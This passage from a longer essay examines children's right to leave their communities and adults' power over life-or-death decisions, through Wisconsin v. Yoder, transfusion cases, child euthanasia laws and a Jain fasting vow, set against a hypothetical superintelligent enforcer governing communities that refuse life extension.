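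Estrangement would also remain a problem. The broadcaster Esther Rantzen, who joined Dignitas in 2023, has said that the law may leave her to die alone in Zurich rather than at home with her family. An enforcer could fly her relatives out and protect them from the police, but it could not make an unwilling son come, or stop a devout colleague from thinking him a killer if he did, unless it overrode their beliefs. The son in the imagined family could also become estranged from his parents, although he would be leaving in order to live.

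The enforcer could spare people the journey by letting them die at home under another community's rule, but that would largely undo the home community's ban. A small clinic just outside the boundary would be a reasonable compromise. The patient's family could reach it within minutes, though a mother who believed her daughter was committing a grave sin might still stay away.

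## Wisconsin v. Yoder and a child's ability to leave

Patients who travel abroad or to another state for an assisted death are adults who know where they want to go. A child depends on her parents for most of what she learns, so by the time she is old enough to leave, they have influenced both her skills and her wishes. The leading American case on the limits of that influence is *Wisconsin v. Yoder* (1972), in which the U.S. Supreme Court allowed Amish parents to end their children's schooling at fourteen or fifteen. The justices disagreed about who speaks for a child whose parents want her to stay in their community. Nobody's life was at stake in that case, so the imagined family's nine-year-old daughter has far more to lose if that question is answered wrongly.

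### Three families and a $5 fine

Jonas Yoder and Wallace Miller belonged to the Old Order Amish, and Adin Yutzy to the Conservative Amish Mennonite Church. They lived in Green County, Wisconsin, where state law required parents to send their children to school until sixteen. Frieda Yoder and Barbara Miller, both fifteen, and Vernon Yutzy, fourteen, had finished eighth grade at a public school, and their parents refused to send them to school any longer. The county court convicted the three fathers and fined them $5 each. The Wisconsin Supreme Court reversed the convictions, and the state appealed to the U.S. Supreme Court.

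Before the trial, the families' lawyer suggested a compromise that Pennsylvania already used. Amish teenagers there went to an Amish vocational school for three hours a week, worked on the farm or in the house under their parents' supervision the rest of the time, and kept a journal of what they did. Wisconsin's school superintendent turned the compromise down because it was not "substantially equivalent" to the education in local schools.

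The Amish generally accept eight years of schooling, since their children need to read the Bible, farm well and deal with outsiders. They object to high school because it rewards competition and worldly success. They also object that it takes teenagers away from home when they should be learning Amish work and preparing for adult baptism, which commits them to the church's rules. John Hostetler, an expert on Amish society, testified that compulsory high school could do the children great psychological harm and would eventually destroy the Old Order Amish church community in the United States.

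### Why the parents won

Wisconsin accepted that the parents were sincere, so the case depended on whether the state's interest in schooling was strong enough to override their religion. The state argued that education prepares children to be good citizens and to support themselves. Chief Justice Warren Burger, writing for the majority, agreed, but he found that one or two more years of school would add very little for Amish children. None of the Green County Amish was known to have committed a crime or taken public assistance, and none was unemployed.

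Wisconsin also argued that some children would leave the Amish and be badly prepared for life outside. Burger called this "highly speculative". The state had given no specific evidence of how many left, or that those who did became a burden on anyone. He also thought employers would welcome reliable people with practical farm training.

Even if that shows leavers would not need welfare, they might still be unable to live the life they had left for. Justice Byron White, who joined Burger's opinion, took this concern more seriously. He wrote that some Amish children might want to become nuclear physicists or ballet dancers, and that a state may try to give them an option besides the life they already know. White found the case close but sided with the parents because eight years of school had already given the children basic literacy, and Wisconsin had not shown that they would be unable to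 learn more later. He said it would have been "a very different case" for him if their religion had forbidden all schooling.

Burger limited the ruling in several ways. He stressed that nobody had shown harm to the children's physical or mental health, and accepted that a state may overrule parents whose decisions "jeopardize the health or safety of the child". The parents' reasons also had to be religious. If the Amish had rejected modern values for philosophical reasons, as Henry Thoreau did at Walden Pond, the Constitution's protection of religion would not have covered them. Burger also pointed to the Amish's three centuries of history, which he thought few other groups could match.

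The family's community might fail Yoder's requirements on religion and history before anyone asked about health. If its members refuse life extension because they think a life with an end means more, their reason seems philosophical, like Thoreau's, rather than religious. No group can have a centuries-long history of refusing a treatment that doesn't yet exist, although an old faith might apply an old teaching to it. These two requirements kept the exemption narrow. An enforcer would have little reason to copy them, because the daughter's position is the same whether her parents' belief is religious or philosophical, old or new.

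### The one child who testified

Frieda Yoder was the only one of the three children to testify. On cross-examination she agreed that her religion was the only reason she was not at school. Justice Potter Stewart pointed out in a short concurrence that nothing suggested the children's beliefs differed from their parents'. For him, the case was about whether a state could treat the parents as criminals, not about the right of Amish children to attend high school if they wanted to. Burger also left that question open, writing that the children were not parties to the case and that Wisconsin had never claimed the parents were keeping them out of school against their will.

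Justice William Douglas dissented in part. He agreed that Jonas Yoder should win, because Yoder's daughter Frieda had told the court her own views. But nobody had asked Barbara Miller or Vernon Yutzy for theirs, and Douglas wanted new hearings before their fathers got an exemption. He argued that excusing the parents would in practice impose their idea of religious duty on the children, who had no other court in which to object. He thought the state might well be able to overrule the parents if a child wanted to go to high school and was mature enough for that wish to count.

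Douglas thought it was practical to ask the children for their views. Judges regularly listen to much younger children in custody disputes, and he cited a Texas case in which an appeal court faulted a judge for refusing to hear an eight-year-old. A 1968 survey had found only 256 school-age Amish children in Wisconsin.

Burger replied that parents who choose a church school rarely consult their teenagers either. The comparison isn't very close. A church school normally meets the state's standards, and a pupil who rejects its religion can still use what she learned there, whereas a teenager who has left school altogether has less schooling to rely on.

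Asking Barbara and Vernon would probably have done no harm. But a hearing like Frieda's is a weak safeguard. Her father was on trial, and the lawyer asked her why she was not at school, not what she would do if her father had no objection. Even a private hearing would record only what a child wants at fifteen. A child who has learned that high school endangers her soul will sincerely say she doesn't want to go. Douglas's proposal would protect a child who already disagrees with her parents, but it would do little for one who has never had a reason to disagree.

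### Rights held in trust

In a 1980 essay, the philosopher Joel Feinberg sorted moral rights by who can hold them. Children and adults both have a right not to be assaulted. Only adults have rights that depend on mature choice, such as the right to practise the religion they prefer. Children have a right to care they can't provide for themselves. They also have what Feinberg called "rights-in-trust", which are adult freedoms that a child can't use yet but that other people can destroy in advance. Parents who sold the land their daughter was due to inherit at eighteen would wrong her in this way, even if she was five and knew nothing about it.

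Feinberg called these rights together the child's "right to an open future", and he wanted education to send children into adult life with as many options as possible. Bandman (2001), in *A Friendly Critique of a Child's Right to an Open Future*, uses *Yoder* as a test case and says it shows what happens to a fifteen-year-old who is denied the right to decide on her education. Barbara Miller was fifteen, but nobody knows whether she wanted to decide differently from her parents. On Feinberg's view, her wishes at fifteen wouldn't settle the matter, because a right-in-trust also protects the wishes she might have at twenty-five.

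Susan Moller Okin was more concerned with whether people can use the right to leave once they have it. In many traditional groups a girl gets less schooling than her brothers, marries early, and grows up believing that a good woman stays. At eighteen the law gives her the same right to leave as anyone else, but her upbringing has left her little ability to use it. Okin, quoted by Ben-Porath, calls being unable to leave the group in which one grew up "a serious violation" of the freedom that is basic to liberalism. Her argument would also apply if the family's community educated girls and boys equally well but taught both that only a coward wants to outlive their parents.

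### In defence of parents and communities

The political theorist William Galston would give communities much more freedom. *À propos de The Practice of Liberal Pluralism de William Galston* (Bolagnos, Dumitru et al., 2006) explains his central idea of "expressive liberty". People have it when nobody stops them from living by their deepest beliefs about what gives life meaning, or makes it much harder for them to do so. Galston sided with fundamentalist parents who objected to the contents of school textbooks. He opposes schooling designed to make children autonomous, because a habit of questioning everything can spread into private life and weaken convictions that people want to live by. He thinks enforcing citizens' basic rights and the right to leave will usually be enough to protect community members.

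Expressive liberty is the freedom to live by one's beliefs, however one came to hold them. That idea fits the daughter's parents, who chose their community as adults, better than it fits her. At nine, she is still acquiring the beliefs that her expressive liberty will later protect, and other people are choosing most of them. A reviewer of Galston's *Liberal Pluralism* complains that, in the hardest cases, Galston needs a more detailed argument that a group's practices don't imprison its members or violate their bodily and psychological integrity.

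Intervention can also do damage. After allegations of rape, child abuse and forced underage marriage, Texas officials removed 439 children and young women from a ranch belonging to the polygamous sect whose "lost boys" struggled after leaving. Ben-Porath accepts that the officials were trying to protect those they removed, but calls the intervention crude and notes that some of the women had not wanted it. She also cites the political theorist Jacob Levy, who says that a group isn't a culture if its members lose nothing by leaving. An enforcer could make the daughter's departure painless only by ensuring that she had nothing there she would miss.

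Several writers doubt that Feinberg has described a right at all. Ebels-Duggan, in *Featured Philosop-her*, points out that the Amish too want their children to live by values they accept for themselves, so Amish parents have failed if their grown daughter follows the practices without accepting the values. A policy of maximising options also favours the majority's way of life, because the wider society offers a young adult far more ways to live, even though being Amish is rarely one of them for somebody who grew up in a suburb. Millum, in *No right to an open future*, argues that no separate right of this kind exists, and that any sound claim made in its name rests on the child's interests or on rights that nobody disputes.

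These objections are fairly strong against compelling two more years of high school, but much weaker against telling the daughter that she need not die of old age. Telling her takes about an hour, and its importance doesn't depend on counting her options. Millum's own approach is enough to justify it, since she clearly has an interest in not dying at eighty just because nobody told her about a treatment.

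*The Right to Reasonable Exit and a Religious Education for Moderate Autonomy* proposes a middle position. Schools would aim to give pupils a reasonable ability to leave their community when they find membership too painful, but would not try to make them people who rationally choose all their beliefs. This might be a good standard for most communities, because someone who is badly treated usually knows it. But the daughter could be happy at forty in a community that refuses life extension. She might lose her youth, or die, before she had any reason to complain, so she has to be able to leave while she is still content.

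### What high retention can show

Amish parents could answer much of this by pointing to their grown children. Many of those children spend a year or more free of church rules. If nearly all the grown children still accept baptism, perhaps their upbringing did not trap them.

The evidence in *Yoder* on how many Amish children stayed in the faith is old and inconsistent. Burger saw no specific evidence of losses, yet White, who joined his opinion, wrote that many children left the faith when they came of age. White relied on Hostetler's testimony that the Amish population was growing but had also lost members. Douglas cited Hostetler's 1968 book, which reports that losses were very limited in some districts and considerable in others, and that one Pennsylvania church had lost 30 per cent. Other writers had reported rates of up to 50 per cent. A reliable figure would require a study that followed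 every child born in a settlement until adulthood, and none of the opinions describes one.

The opinions also don't quote anyone who had left the Amish. A dissenting judge in the Wisconsin court wrote that large numbers of young people left and then had to make their way in the world, but he didn't say how they fared. The difficulties of the "lost boys" are a reason to ask former Amish people what they lacked when they left, but the boys came from a different sect, so their experience can't replace those answers.

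The same figure can also support either side. If half of all Amish children leave, leaving is clearly possible, but many children need preparation for life outside. If hardly any leave, Wisconsin had less reason to insist on preparing them, but they might be staying because they lack that preparation.

Suppose a careful study of the family's community found that 90 per cent of the children raised there were still members at thirty. That would be some evidence that most people could bear living there and that the community was not generally cruel. But the figure would not distinguish a woman who loves the place from one who has never heard of the treatment, one who couldn't earn a living elsewhere, or one who can't face losing her mother.

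Changes in the share of members who stay would be more informative than the share itself. If 90 per cent still stayed after the enforcer offered everyone a home, an income and clear information, that would be good evidence that they wanted to stay. If the share instead fell to 40 per cent, many of those who left had probably stayed until then because they lacked one of these things, and interviews with them could help to show which.

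A survey of thirty-year-olds would also miss members who might leave later, perhaps at sixty-five, when ageing has become real to them. Others might decide to leave but die before they could, and a count of living members would exclude them.

### Storybooks and vaccines

For decades, several federal courts treated *Yoder* as a ruling about the Amish and little else. The Supreme Court rejected that view in *Mahmoud v. Taylor* in June 2025. A Maryland school board had refused to let parents with religious objections withdraw their young children from lessons that used storybooks with LGBTQ themes. According to the Second Circuit's *Miller v. McDonald* (2026), *Mahmoud* turned *Yoder* into a general rule. Under that rule, a law that burdens parents as Wisconsin's did, by substantially interfering with a child's religious development, must pass *strict scrutiny* even if it treats religious and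 non-religious people alike. Strict scrutiny requires the government to show that the law serves an interest of the highest order and is narrowly tailored to it.

*Miller* tested whether the rule also covers medicine. New York ended its religious exemption from school vaccination in June 2019, after the country's worst measles outbreak in more than 25 years. Legislators heard that investigators had traced 44 cases to one child with an exemption. The state later fined three Amish schools a total of $118,000 for admitting pupils without vaccination records. The parents refused to vaccinate their children, and they would not teach them at home because they believe learning in a group is vital to a child's spiritual development.

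The Second Circuit, a federal appeals court, ruled against the parents and schools in March 2025. On 8 December 2025, according to SCOTUSblog's *Miller v. McDonald*, the Supreme Court cancelled that judgment and told the Second Circuit to reconsider the case in light of *Mahmoud*. The Supreme Court had not ruled for the parents, and the Second Circuit reached the same result again on 30 June 2026.

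The court accepted that the burden on the parents might be serious, but held that it was of a different kind. New York's law does not control what children learn, make them affirm a belief, or put a school official in their parents' place. The parents argued that vaccination burdens them more than a storybook does, because they can correct a lesson at home but cannot reverse a vaccination. The court replied that a greater burden is not necessarily the same kind of burden.

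*Chautauqua Co. Amish school at center of vaccine case* (Wooten, 2026) reported in October that the Amish parents and schools have asked the Supreme Court to hear the case a second time. Physicians for Informed Consent (2026), a group that opposes vaccine mandates, filed a brief on their side the following month. James Childs, a father in Maine, asked the justices for an emergency order to let his son attend school without two required vaccines, but they refused on 3 December 2026. NPR's *Supreme Court rules against parent challenging state vaccine laws on religious grounds* (2026) reports that Justices Samuel Alito and Neil Gorsuch would have ruled for him. The Associated Press' *Supreme Court rejects emergency appeal for religious exemption* (2026) reports that his side had relied on *Mahmoud* and that the lawsuit continues. The refusal is a setback for such parents, but it doesn't decide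 what *Yoder* means for medicine.

If the Second Circuit is right, the daughter's parents might have more protection against a lesson about life extension than against the treatment itself. A compulsory lesson could interfere with her religious development in the way *Mahmoud* describes. A law requiring every child to have the treatment would look more like New York's vaccine law. That seems backwards, since the lesson leaves the decision open and the treatment changes her body.

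But both conclusions are open to challenge. The Second Circuit endorsed another court's reasoning that vaccination protects other people. Because ageing isn't contagious, forcing the treatment on a child would protect only her, so the vaccine cases support it less than they first appear to. The lesson could probably survive strict scrutiny, because keeping a child from dying through ignorance is about as important an interest as a government can have, and a short statement of facts is a narrow way to serve it. The statement could also leave out moral messages of the kind that parents rejected in the Maryland storybooks.

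### Does refusing life extension harm a child?

The Supreme Court ruled for the parents in *Yoder* partly because nobody had shown that leaving school at fourteen or fifteen would harm the children's health. Whether the family's community could also claim that no harm to health had been shown depends a good deal on how the treatment works.

If it can reverse ageing at any time of life, the daughter loses almost nothing by going without it from nine to eighteen. A judge who considered only her childhood would find her as healthy as any other girl, and her parents would pass Burger's test. But she may die at eighty because of what they taught her, seventy-one years after anyone last asked whether they were putting her health at risk.

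A judge who considered her whole life would have to decide who was responsible for that death. If she understood the treatment at thirty and could easily have had it, she made her own decision, and her parents only influenced it, as parents influence most things. If she never had a real chance to take it, her upbringing contributed to her death. *Yoder* treats a child's health and her ability to leave as separate matters, but here the judge must decide whether she was able to leave before deciding whether her parents harmed her health.

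Now suppose the treatment works only if doctors start it before puberty. Her parents' refusal would then decide how long she lives, whatever she thinks at eighteen, and they would fail Burger's test while she is still a child. If she could stop the treatment later and begin to age, the enforcer should let her have it despite their objection, because she could then still choose either life. If it could never be stopped, she would lose the natural old age her parents value, but she would have centuries to think about almost everything else. That still seems the smaller loss, although her parents would be right that someone had made a permanent choice for her.

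Burger's test also covers mental health, and the parents have a point here. Hostetler feared that high school would damage Amish children by setting them against everything they had learned at home. A nine-year-old who discovers that her mother could live but intends to die may be frightened and angry for years. That risk is a reason to tell her gently, over time, and with her parents present if they are willing. It can't justify never telling her, because she will watch them age, and she may be angrier if she learns at forty that their aging was avoidable.

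### What she needs before staying is a choice

Alexander's UniGov would give the daughter a class about the other communities, and Tegmark's AI would give her a basic education that covers her freedom to move. Both would help, but effective exit takes more than knowledge. Before anyone treats her staying as a choice, all of the following should be true:

- She knows that people elsewhere don't age, what the treatment does, what can go wrong with it, and how late in life it still works.
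- She knows that she may leave without permission, and whom to tell.
- She has heard from people who left, including some who regret it, and from old people who stayed.
- She can read, write and calculate well enough to follow a doctor's explanation and learn a trade elsewhere.
- She can talk in private to an adult outside the community who won't report the conversation to her parents.
- She has lived outside for a few months and come home without any penalty.
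- A home, an income, the treatment and at least a few people she already knows are waiting for her.
- Her family may write to her and visit her after she goes, whatever the elders think.
- If she decides to stay, she can change her mind at any age.

Eight years of ordinary schooling would probably cover the reading and arithmetic, as White thought they had for the Amish children, but not necessarily anything else on the list. Burger's confidence that employers would value Amish work habits was also based on the economy of 1972. If superintelligent machines do most of the work, her farming skill may earn her nothing, so her income has to come from the enforcer or her new community.

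Although the enforcer can't spare the daughter or her mother the grief of parting, it can stop the elders from ordering the mother never to speak to her again. They would be using that order to keep the daughter in the community.

Her yes can count from a younger age than her no. Douglas cited psychologists who thought that a fourteen-year-old's moral judgement was close to an adult's. If the treatment can be stopped later, her yes at fourteen should be enough to begin it. A no at that age should only postpone the question until she is grown, and even then a no should not bind her. If she has had everything on the list and still says at thirty that she wants to grow old as her parents did, the enforcer should believe her. Her upbringing will have influenced that answer, as any upbringing would, but she will have had what she needed to reject it.

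The community may object that it would not survive such an arrangement, as Hostetler feared for the Amish, and it could be right. If most of its daughters left, the village might shrink to a few dozen ageing people. That would be a real loss to the parents, who would grow old with fewer neighbours. But they would still be free to live and die as they chose and to persuade anyone who would listen, and they have no right to keep a daughter ignorant so that she will stay.

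Burger wrote that the Amish should not have to migrate to a more tolerant place to keep their faith. Under a single superintelligence, no such place would exist. The enforcer should therefore require only what the daughter needs to choose, and leave the rest of her upbringing to her parents. It does not need to send her to high school or teach her that a long life is better than a short one.

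## Children and life-or-death decisions: transfusions, euthanasia for minors and fasting

The Amish parents won *Wisconsin v. Yoder* partly because nobody had shown that leaving school endangered a child's health. When a child's life is in danger, courts in many countries overrule the parents, and often the child as well. They usually reason that adults should keep a child alive until she can choose for herself. That principle would resolve much of the case of the healthy nine-year-old daughter in the imagined family. It is much harder to apply to a child who is already dying, and Belgium and the Netherlands let doctors end the lives of some of these children.

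### Prince v. Massachusetts

One evening in December 1941, Sarah Prince, a Jehovah's Witness, took her nine-year-old niece Betty Simmons, who was in her custody, to sell religious magazines on the streets of Brockton, Massachusetts. Prince had first told the children to stay at home, but she gave in when they cried. Betty believed the work was her religious duty. State law forbade girls under eighteen to sell magazines in the street, and Prince was convicted of letting Betty do it. According to the First Amendment Encyclopedia, Prince refused to base her appeal on press freedom, which she considered secular, and relied on her rights as a believer and a guardian.

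In *Prince v. Massachusetts* (1944), the U.S. Supreme Court upheld the conviction of a woman who had let her niece Betty sell religious magazines with her. Justice Wiley Rutledge wrote for the Court that parents may become martyrs themselves but may not make "martyrs of their children" before the children are old enough to "make that choice for themselves". He also wrote that religious freedom does not include the liberty to expose a child to ill health or death. Justice Frank Murphy dissented, arguing that the state had not shown that selling magazines beside her aunt put Betty in any real danger.

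Murphy had a point, and the remark about martyrs went well beyond the facts of the case. Judges soon heard cases that fitted the remark better. In 1968 the Supreme Court cited *Prince* in a one-line decision affirming a ruling that let Washington State judges order transfusions for the children of Jehovah's Witnesses.

Rutledge's sentence limits what parents may do and leaves the grown child free to die for the same faith. But it doesn't explain how a court can tell that a child is ready to choose, or what adults should do for a child who will die before growing up.

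### Two teenagers who refused blood

In September 1990 an English judge had to decide whether doctors could give blood transfusions to a fifteen-year-old boy with leukaemia. He and his parents were Jehovah's Witnesses, who believe that the Bible forbids them to accept blood. His doctors put the chance of remission at 80 to 90 per cent with the standard drugs, which required transfusions, and at about 60 per cent with a treatment that avoided blood. In a Gresham College lecture on the case, *Re E*, Goold (2021) describes the boy as eloquent and thoughtful and asks the audience to imagine having to decide.

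Mr Justice Ward found the boy intelligent and sincere, but thought he did not fully grasp how he would die or what his family would go through as they watched. Ward also thought the boy's faith might weaken in later years, and he authorised the transfusions. By the usual account, the boy refused further blood once he was eighteen, and died.

The order was not pointless, even though the boy believed at eighteen what he had believed at fifteen. Ward could not have known that he would, and the boy had more than two years in which he could have changed his mind. The order also placed a real burden on him, because for those years doctors could put into his body something he thought God had forbidden. We can't tell from one case how often young people in his position are later glad that a court overruled them, and only those whom the courts kept alive could tell us.

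Ward's test was also very demanding. Few adults could describe how leukaemia would kill them, and an adult who refuses blood doesn't have to. A child may fail the test simply because kind adults have spared them the details.

English courts have kept to this approach. Mental Health Law Online's *Re X (A Child)* (2020) summarises a ruling in which a judge ordered a transfusion for a fifteen-year-old Jehovah's Witness and accepted that a court may overrule a child who understands the treatment well enough to consent to it. Mills & Reeve's *Decision-making by 16-17 year olds* describes how the Court of Appeal later rejected appeals by a sixteen-year-old girl and a seventeen-year-old boy. A note from University Hospital Southampton attributes such rulings to "judicial obstinacy", since Parliament gave sixteen- and seventeen-year-olds the power to consent to treatment, but concedes that they probably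 save some young lives.

Neither the girl in *Re X* nor her mother would consent, but neither would resist if the court ordered the transfusion. They may have found an order easier to accept than a choice, because the girl could then survive without having disobeyed her religion. An enforcer could offer the same relief by ordering a child's treatment, and it could also forbid her community to punish or expel her for receiving it.

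The Canadian courts give a young person's view more weight, at least in principle. A.C. was two months short of fifteen when she went into hospital in Manitoba with internal bleeding caused by Crohn's disease, according to York University's *A.C. v. Manitoba* (2009). She was a devout Jehovah's Witness and had already signed a directive refusing blood. Psychiatrists concluded that she understood why doctors might recommend a transfusion and what could happen without one. A judge accepted that she had the capacity to decide but still ordered the transfusion, and she recovered after receiving it.

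Manitoba's law let courts order any treatment in the best interests of a child under sixteen. Patients aged sixteen or over could refuse treatment unless they could not understand the decision or its consequences. A.C. argued that the law was unconstitutional because it gave her no chance to prove she was as mature as a sixteen-year-old. The Supreme Court of Canada ruled against her, six to one, in *A.C. v. Manitoba (Director of Child and Family Services)* (2009).

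Carters' *Church Law Bulletin No.26* explains that the six judges in the majority gave two sets of reasons. Justice Rosalie Abella, writing for four of them, held that a child's "best interests" must include respect for her growing maturity. The more capable she is of independent judgement, the more her wishes count, and if a careful inquiry shows that she is mature enough to make the decision, the court ought to respect her decision. Chief Justice Beverley McLachlin, with one colleague, thought the law could draw a line at sixteen, partly because maturity is very hard to assess in an emergency. Justice Ian Binnie dissented because he thought the state had no good reason to overrule someone who had shown that she could decide.

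Abella's approach seems better than Ward's, but nobody applied it to A.C., who was about eighteen by the time of the judgment, three years after the emergency. In *Body Blow*, a critical study of the judgment, Harmon still counts her as a mature minor whom the state forced to accept treatment. In a decision that Lewis Day reproduces, another Canadian judge let a boy refuse transfusions, declaring him a mature minor and prohibiting the use of blood in his treatment. But the judge had also found that transfusions were not clearly essential and might harm him, so respecting his wish was much less dangerous for him than it could have been for A.C.

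### Children who may ask to die

In 2014 Belgium removed the age limit from its euthanasia law. According to the EU Agency for Fundamental Rights' *Requesting euthanasia*, a child of any age may now ask to die if she understands what she is asking for and her parents consent in writing. A child psychiatrist or psychologist must confirm that she understands. She must also have an incurable condition that causes constant physical suffering nobody can relieve and, unlike an adult, she must be close to death.

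Very few children have used Belgium's euthanasia law. The Library of Congress' *Belgium* (2018) reports three cases in 2016 and 2017, and the youngest patient was nine. The Federal Commission for the Control and Evaluation of Euthanasia counted one more in 2025, bringing the total since 2014 to seven. In The Brussels Times' *Two cases of euthanasia among minors*, Professor Wim Distelmans said he had expected small numbers because only about 1,000 minors die in Belgium each year from any cause. Based on his figure, euthanasia accounts for fewer than one in a thousand deaths of minors, compared with 4 per cent of all Belgian deaths in 2025.

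In the Netherlands, a child can request euthanasia from the age of twelve. The Government of the Netherlands requires that the child be able to judge what is best for them and meet the same conditions as an adult, including unbearable suffering with no prospect of improvement. Between twelve and fifteen, the parents or guardian must consent. At sixteen and seventeen, the doctor must involve the parents, but the parents cannot veto the request. NL Times reports that one person between twelve and eighteen died by euthanasia in 2025.

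Since February 2024, separate Dutch rules have covered children from one to twelve. They don't require a request, which most of these children could not make. The doctor and the parents can decide together to end the child's life only if the child is terminally ill and suffering unbearably, and nothing else, including palliative care, can bring relief. The doctor must involve the child as far as possible and be satisfied that the death is not against the child's will. Politicians expected about five cases a year, according to DutchNews' *Netherlands records first euthanasia death of child under 12* (2026), but doctors reported only one in the first two years.

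That child was nearly two. Hart van Nederland's *Arts niet vervolgd na eerste levensbeëindiging bij ernstig zieke peuter* (2026) reports that the child was born after 26 weeks of pregnancy, had very extensive brain damage and several epileptic seizures a day, and was constantly short of breath. Epilepsy medicines hardly helped and had serious side effects. Doctors suspected that the child's mental development had stopped at about six weeks. Nieuws.nl's *Arts handelde zorgvuldig bij kindeuthanasie* reports that the parents asked for the child's life to be ended, and that a review committee later decided the doctor had acted carefully.

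By June 2026 the committee had sent its judgement to the prosecutors, who had to give it serious weight but make their own decision, according to the Ministerie van Volksgezondheid, Welzijn en Sport's *Brief van de minister van Volksgezondheid, Welzijn en Sport* (2026). In September the prosecutors decided not to prosecute. In an interview quoted in Skipr's *OM vervolgt arts niet na euthanasie ernstig zieke peuter* (2026), the doctor said it had felt like having a sword of Damocles overhead for almost a year.

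Dutch parents may agree to the death of a child who has no say, which appears to be what *Prince* forbids, but their beliefs about death don't count as grounds for it. If a couple thought suffering was sacred, or that a short life was a finer one, their child would still have to be as hopelessly ill as any other. The committee meets only after the child has died, which is the weak point of the rules. Fear of prosecution may make doctors careful, but it may also make some of them refuse in cases the rules allow.

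In England a girl of seventeen can't refuse a blood transfusion, while in the Netherlands a girl of sixteen can have help to die even if her parents object. Much of the difference lies in how ill the patients are. The English teenagers could expect to recover and live for decades, whereas the Dutch patient must have no prospect of improvement. Both rules make it harder for a young person to choose death when she has more life ahead of her.

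### A vow for a three-year-old

*Santhara* is a Jain vow to fast until death to purify the soul and detach it from the world. Most people who take it are old or terminally ill. In March 2025, in the Indian city of Indore, the parents of a three-year-old girl with a brain tumour had her take the vow on the advice of a spiritual leader, and she died. According to NDTV's *Terminally Ill 3-Year-Old 'Fasts To Death' In Jain Ritual, Experts Raise Concerns* (2025), doctors had diagnosed the tumour three months earlier. The death became widely known only in May, after the Golden Book of World Records listed it.

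The state's commission for children's rights said it would send a notice to the local authorities. One of its members asked how a three-year-old girl could have consented, Free Press Journal's *Indore* reports. A 23-year-old activist then petitioned the Madhya Pradesh High Court to ban the vow for anyone under eighteen or of unsound mind. On 8 July the court told the parents, the state and national governments, and the National Human Rights Commission to reply within four weeks. The Week's *Death of 3-year-old girl due to 'Santhara'* (2025) gives 25 August as the likely date of the next hearing. The court had apparently not ruled by late 2026.

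It is far from clear that the fast killed her. MedBound Times reports that she died minutes after the vow, and that her parents turned to their faith in her last moments because they thought it would ease her suffering. If so, the tumour killed her, and the ceremony was closer to the baptism of a dying baby than to a fast to death. An enforcer would have little reason to forbid such a ceremony, but good reason to step in if a vow deprived a child of food, water, pain relief or a treatment that might have saved her. Someone would have to find out which was happening before the child died. In Indore, the authorities began their inquiries about six weeks after the girl's death.

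LiveLaw's *MP High Court Issues Notice On PIL Over Minor's Death* quotes the petition's argument that santhara is a conscious decision, which only an adult who understands it should make. The petition does not ask Jains to give up the vow. A Jain who values santhara because it is freely chosen could easily agree with that argument.

It is unsettled whether Indian law allows even adults to take the vow. In August 2015 the Rajasthan High Court held that santhara was a form of suicide and therefore a crime. The Supreme Court of India suspended that ruling later the same month, so adults have been able to continue, but it has not made a final decision. If it upholds the High Court's ruling, a Jain who has waited until eighteen to choose will not be able to take the vow legally.

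### Testing the principle

More exactly, the principle is that adults may not let a child die, or bring about her death, if they can keep her alive until she is able to choose for herself. It shares the concern behind Joel Feinberg's idea of rights held in trust, because a child who dies loses every choice she would have had as an adult.

The family's community can accept this quite easily, as long as the treatment still works on adults and the daughter loses almost nothing by waiting. Her parents can teach her that a natural death is good, and she can decide at eighteen. The community also accepts ordinary medicine, so she would go to hospital if she had appendicitis.

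The enforcer would face a harder decision over progeria, a rare genetic disease that makes children seem to age very fast and usually kills them in their teens. A strict member might call the cure life extension and refuse it. But the principle clearly supports treatment, since a child with progeria is unlikely to reach eighteen without it. The enforcer should provide the cure, and can then let her age normally until she is old enough to decide about any other life extension.

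In a community that lets its members die on request, the principle would exclude children who could recover. A physically healthy fourteen-year-old girl who asks to die should get help with whatever has made her life so bad. No doctor should help her die, even if the adults around her consider such a request normal.

The principle works poorly in the case of the Dutch toddler. If the child had no prospect of ever making a choice, staying alive "until able to choose" would have meant staying alive for as long as machines allowed. With today's medicine that might be a few years, but a community that forbids dying and has cured ageing could keep such a child in pain for centuries. The principle should therefore apply only where there is a reasonable chance that the child will one day be able to choose. Where there is none, the adults have no future choice to protect, and they have to consider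 the child's comfort and what the child seems to want.

A ten-year-old who understands that she is dying of cancer is in a different position. She can already form a wish, but she won't live long enough for the law to treat her as an adult. Making her wait would preserve no later choice and might add weeks of pain. Belgium's rule makes sense for her, and its requirement that death be near excludes children who might recover and change their minds.

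A superintelligence that could cure nearly everything would leave very few children in either position. If it could repair the toddler's brain, the child would no longer meet the condition of having no prospect of improvement, and the principle would require the repair. Better medicine could also end most disputes over blood if a substitute worked equally well and the Witnesses accepted it. Most of the remaining cases would involve families that rejected a cure, unlike Jahi McMath's mother, who wanted more treatment than the hospital would give. Since the child in such a case could recover, the enforcer should treat her even if her parents object, and normally even if she objects too.

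That will sometimes take away more than it preserves. The boy in *Re E* was still ill at eighteen, so he could make the choice that Ward had postponed. A.C.'s bleeding was a single emergency. Afterwards she could keep her faith and refuse blood in future, but she had lost the chance to refuse that transfusion. It would be wrong to tell her that the court had only delayed her decision. The better justification is that she kept nearly all her other choices, including whether to remain a Witness.

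### A fixed age or a test of maturity

The principle depends on knowing when a child is able to choose. A law can set one age for everyone, examine each child, or do some of both:

| Place | Decision | Rule |
|---|---|---|
| England | Refusing treatment that would save one's life | A court may overrule the patient until eighteen |
| Manitoba | The same | Under sixteen, maturity affects how much the refusal counts; from sixteen it stands unless the patient cannot understand the decision |
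| Netherlands | Asking to die | From twelve with the parents' consent; from sixteen without it |
| Belgium | Asking to die | No minimum age, but the child must understand the request, be near death and have the parents' consent |

A fixed age limit is quick to apply and known in advance. In September 2026 the Madhya Pradesh High Court heard the case of a 20-year-old woman whose parents wanted to stop her from becoming a Jain nun. The Indian Express' *Parents can't obstruct daughter's decision to become Jain Saadhvi* (2026) reports that the judge expressed sympathy for both sides but held that nobody may obstruct the liberty of a person over eighteen. He told the police to act if her family tried to stop her. He didn't have to assess her maturity or ask how much the nuns had influenced her.

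But people don't become wise at a fixed age, and the boy in *Re E* was only about two years short of eighteen. Under Abella's approach, a court should instead ask whether the young patient understands the treatment and its risks, and whether her views are stable and reflect her deepest values. It should also consider how far her family, illness or state of mind affects her independence, and what adults who know her well think.

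A child from a close religious community may do well on some of these points and badly on others for the same reason. A.C. held her beliefs firmly enough to put them in writing before she fell ill, but everyone she trusted shared them. An assessor who already thinks her choice is foolish can call her loyal instead of independent and decide that she isn't mature. Ward's worry that the boy's faith might fade has the same fault. He would hardly have refused treatment to a boy who wanted it just because the boy might become a Witness later.

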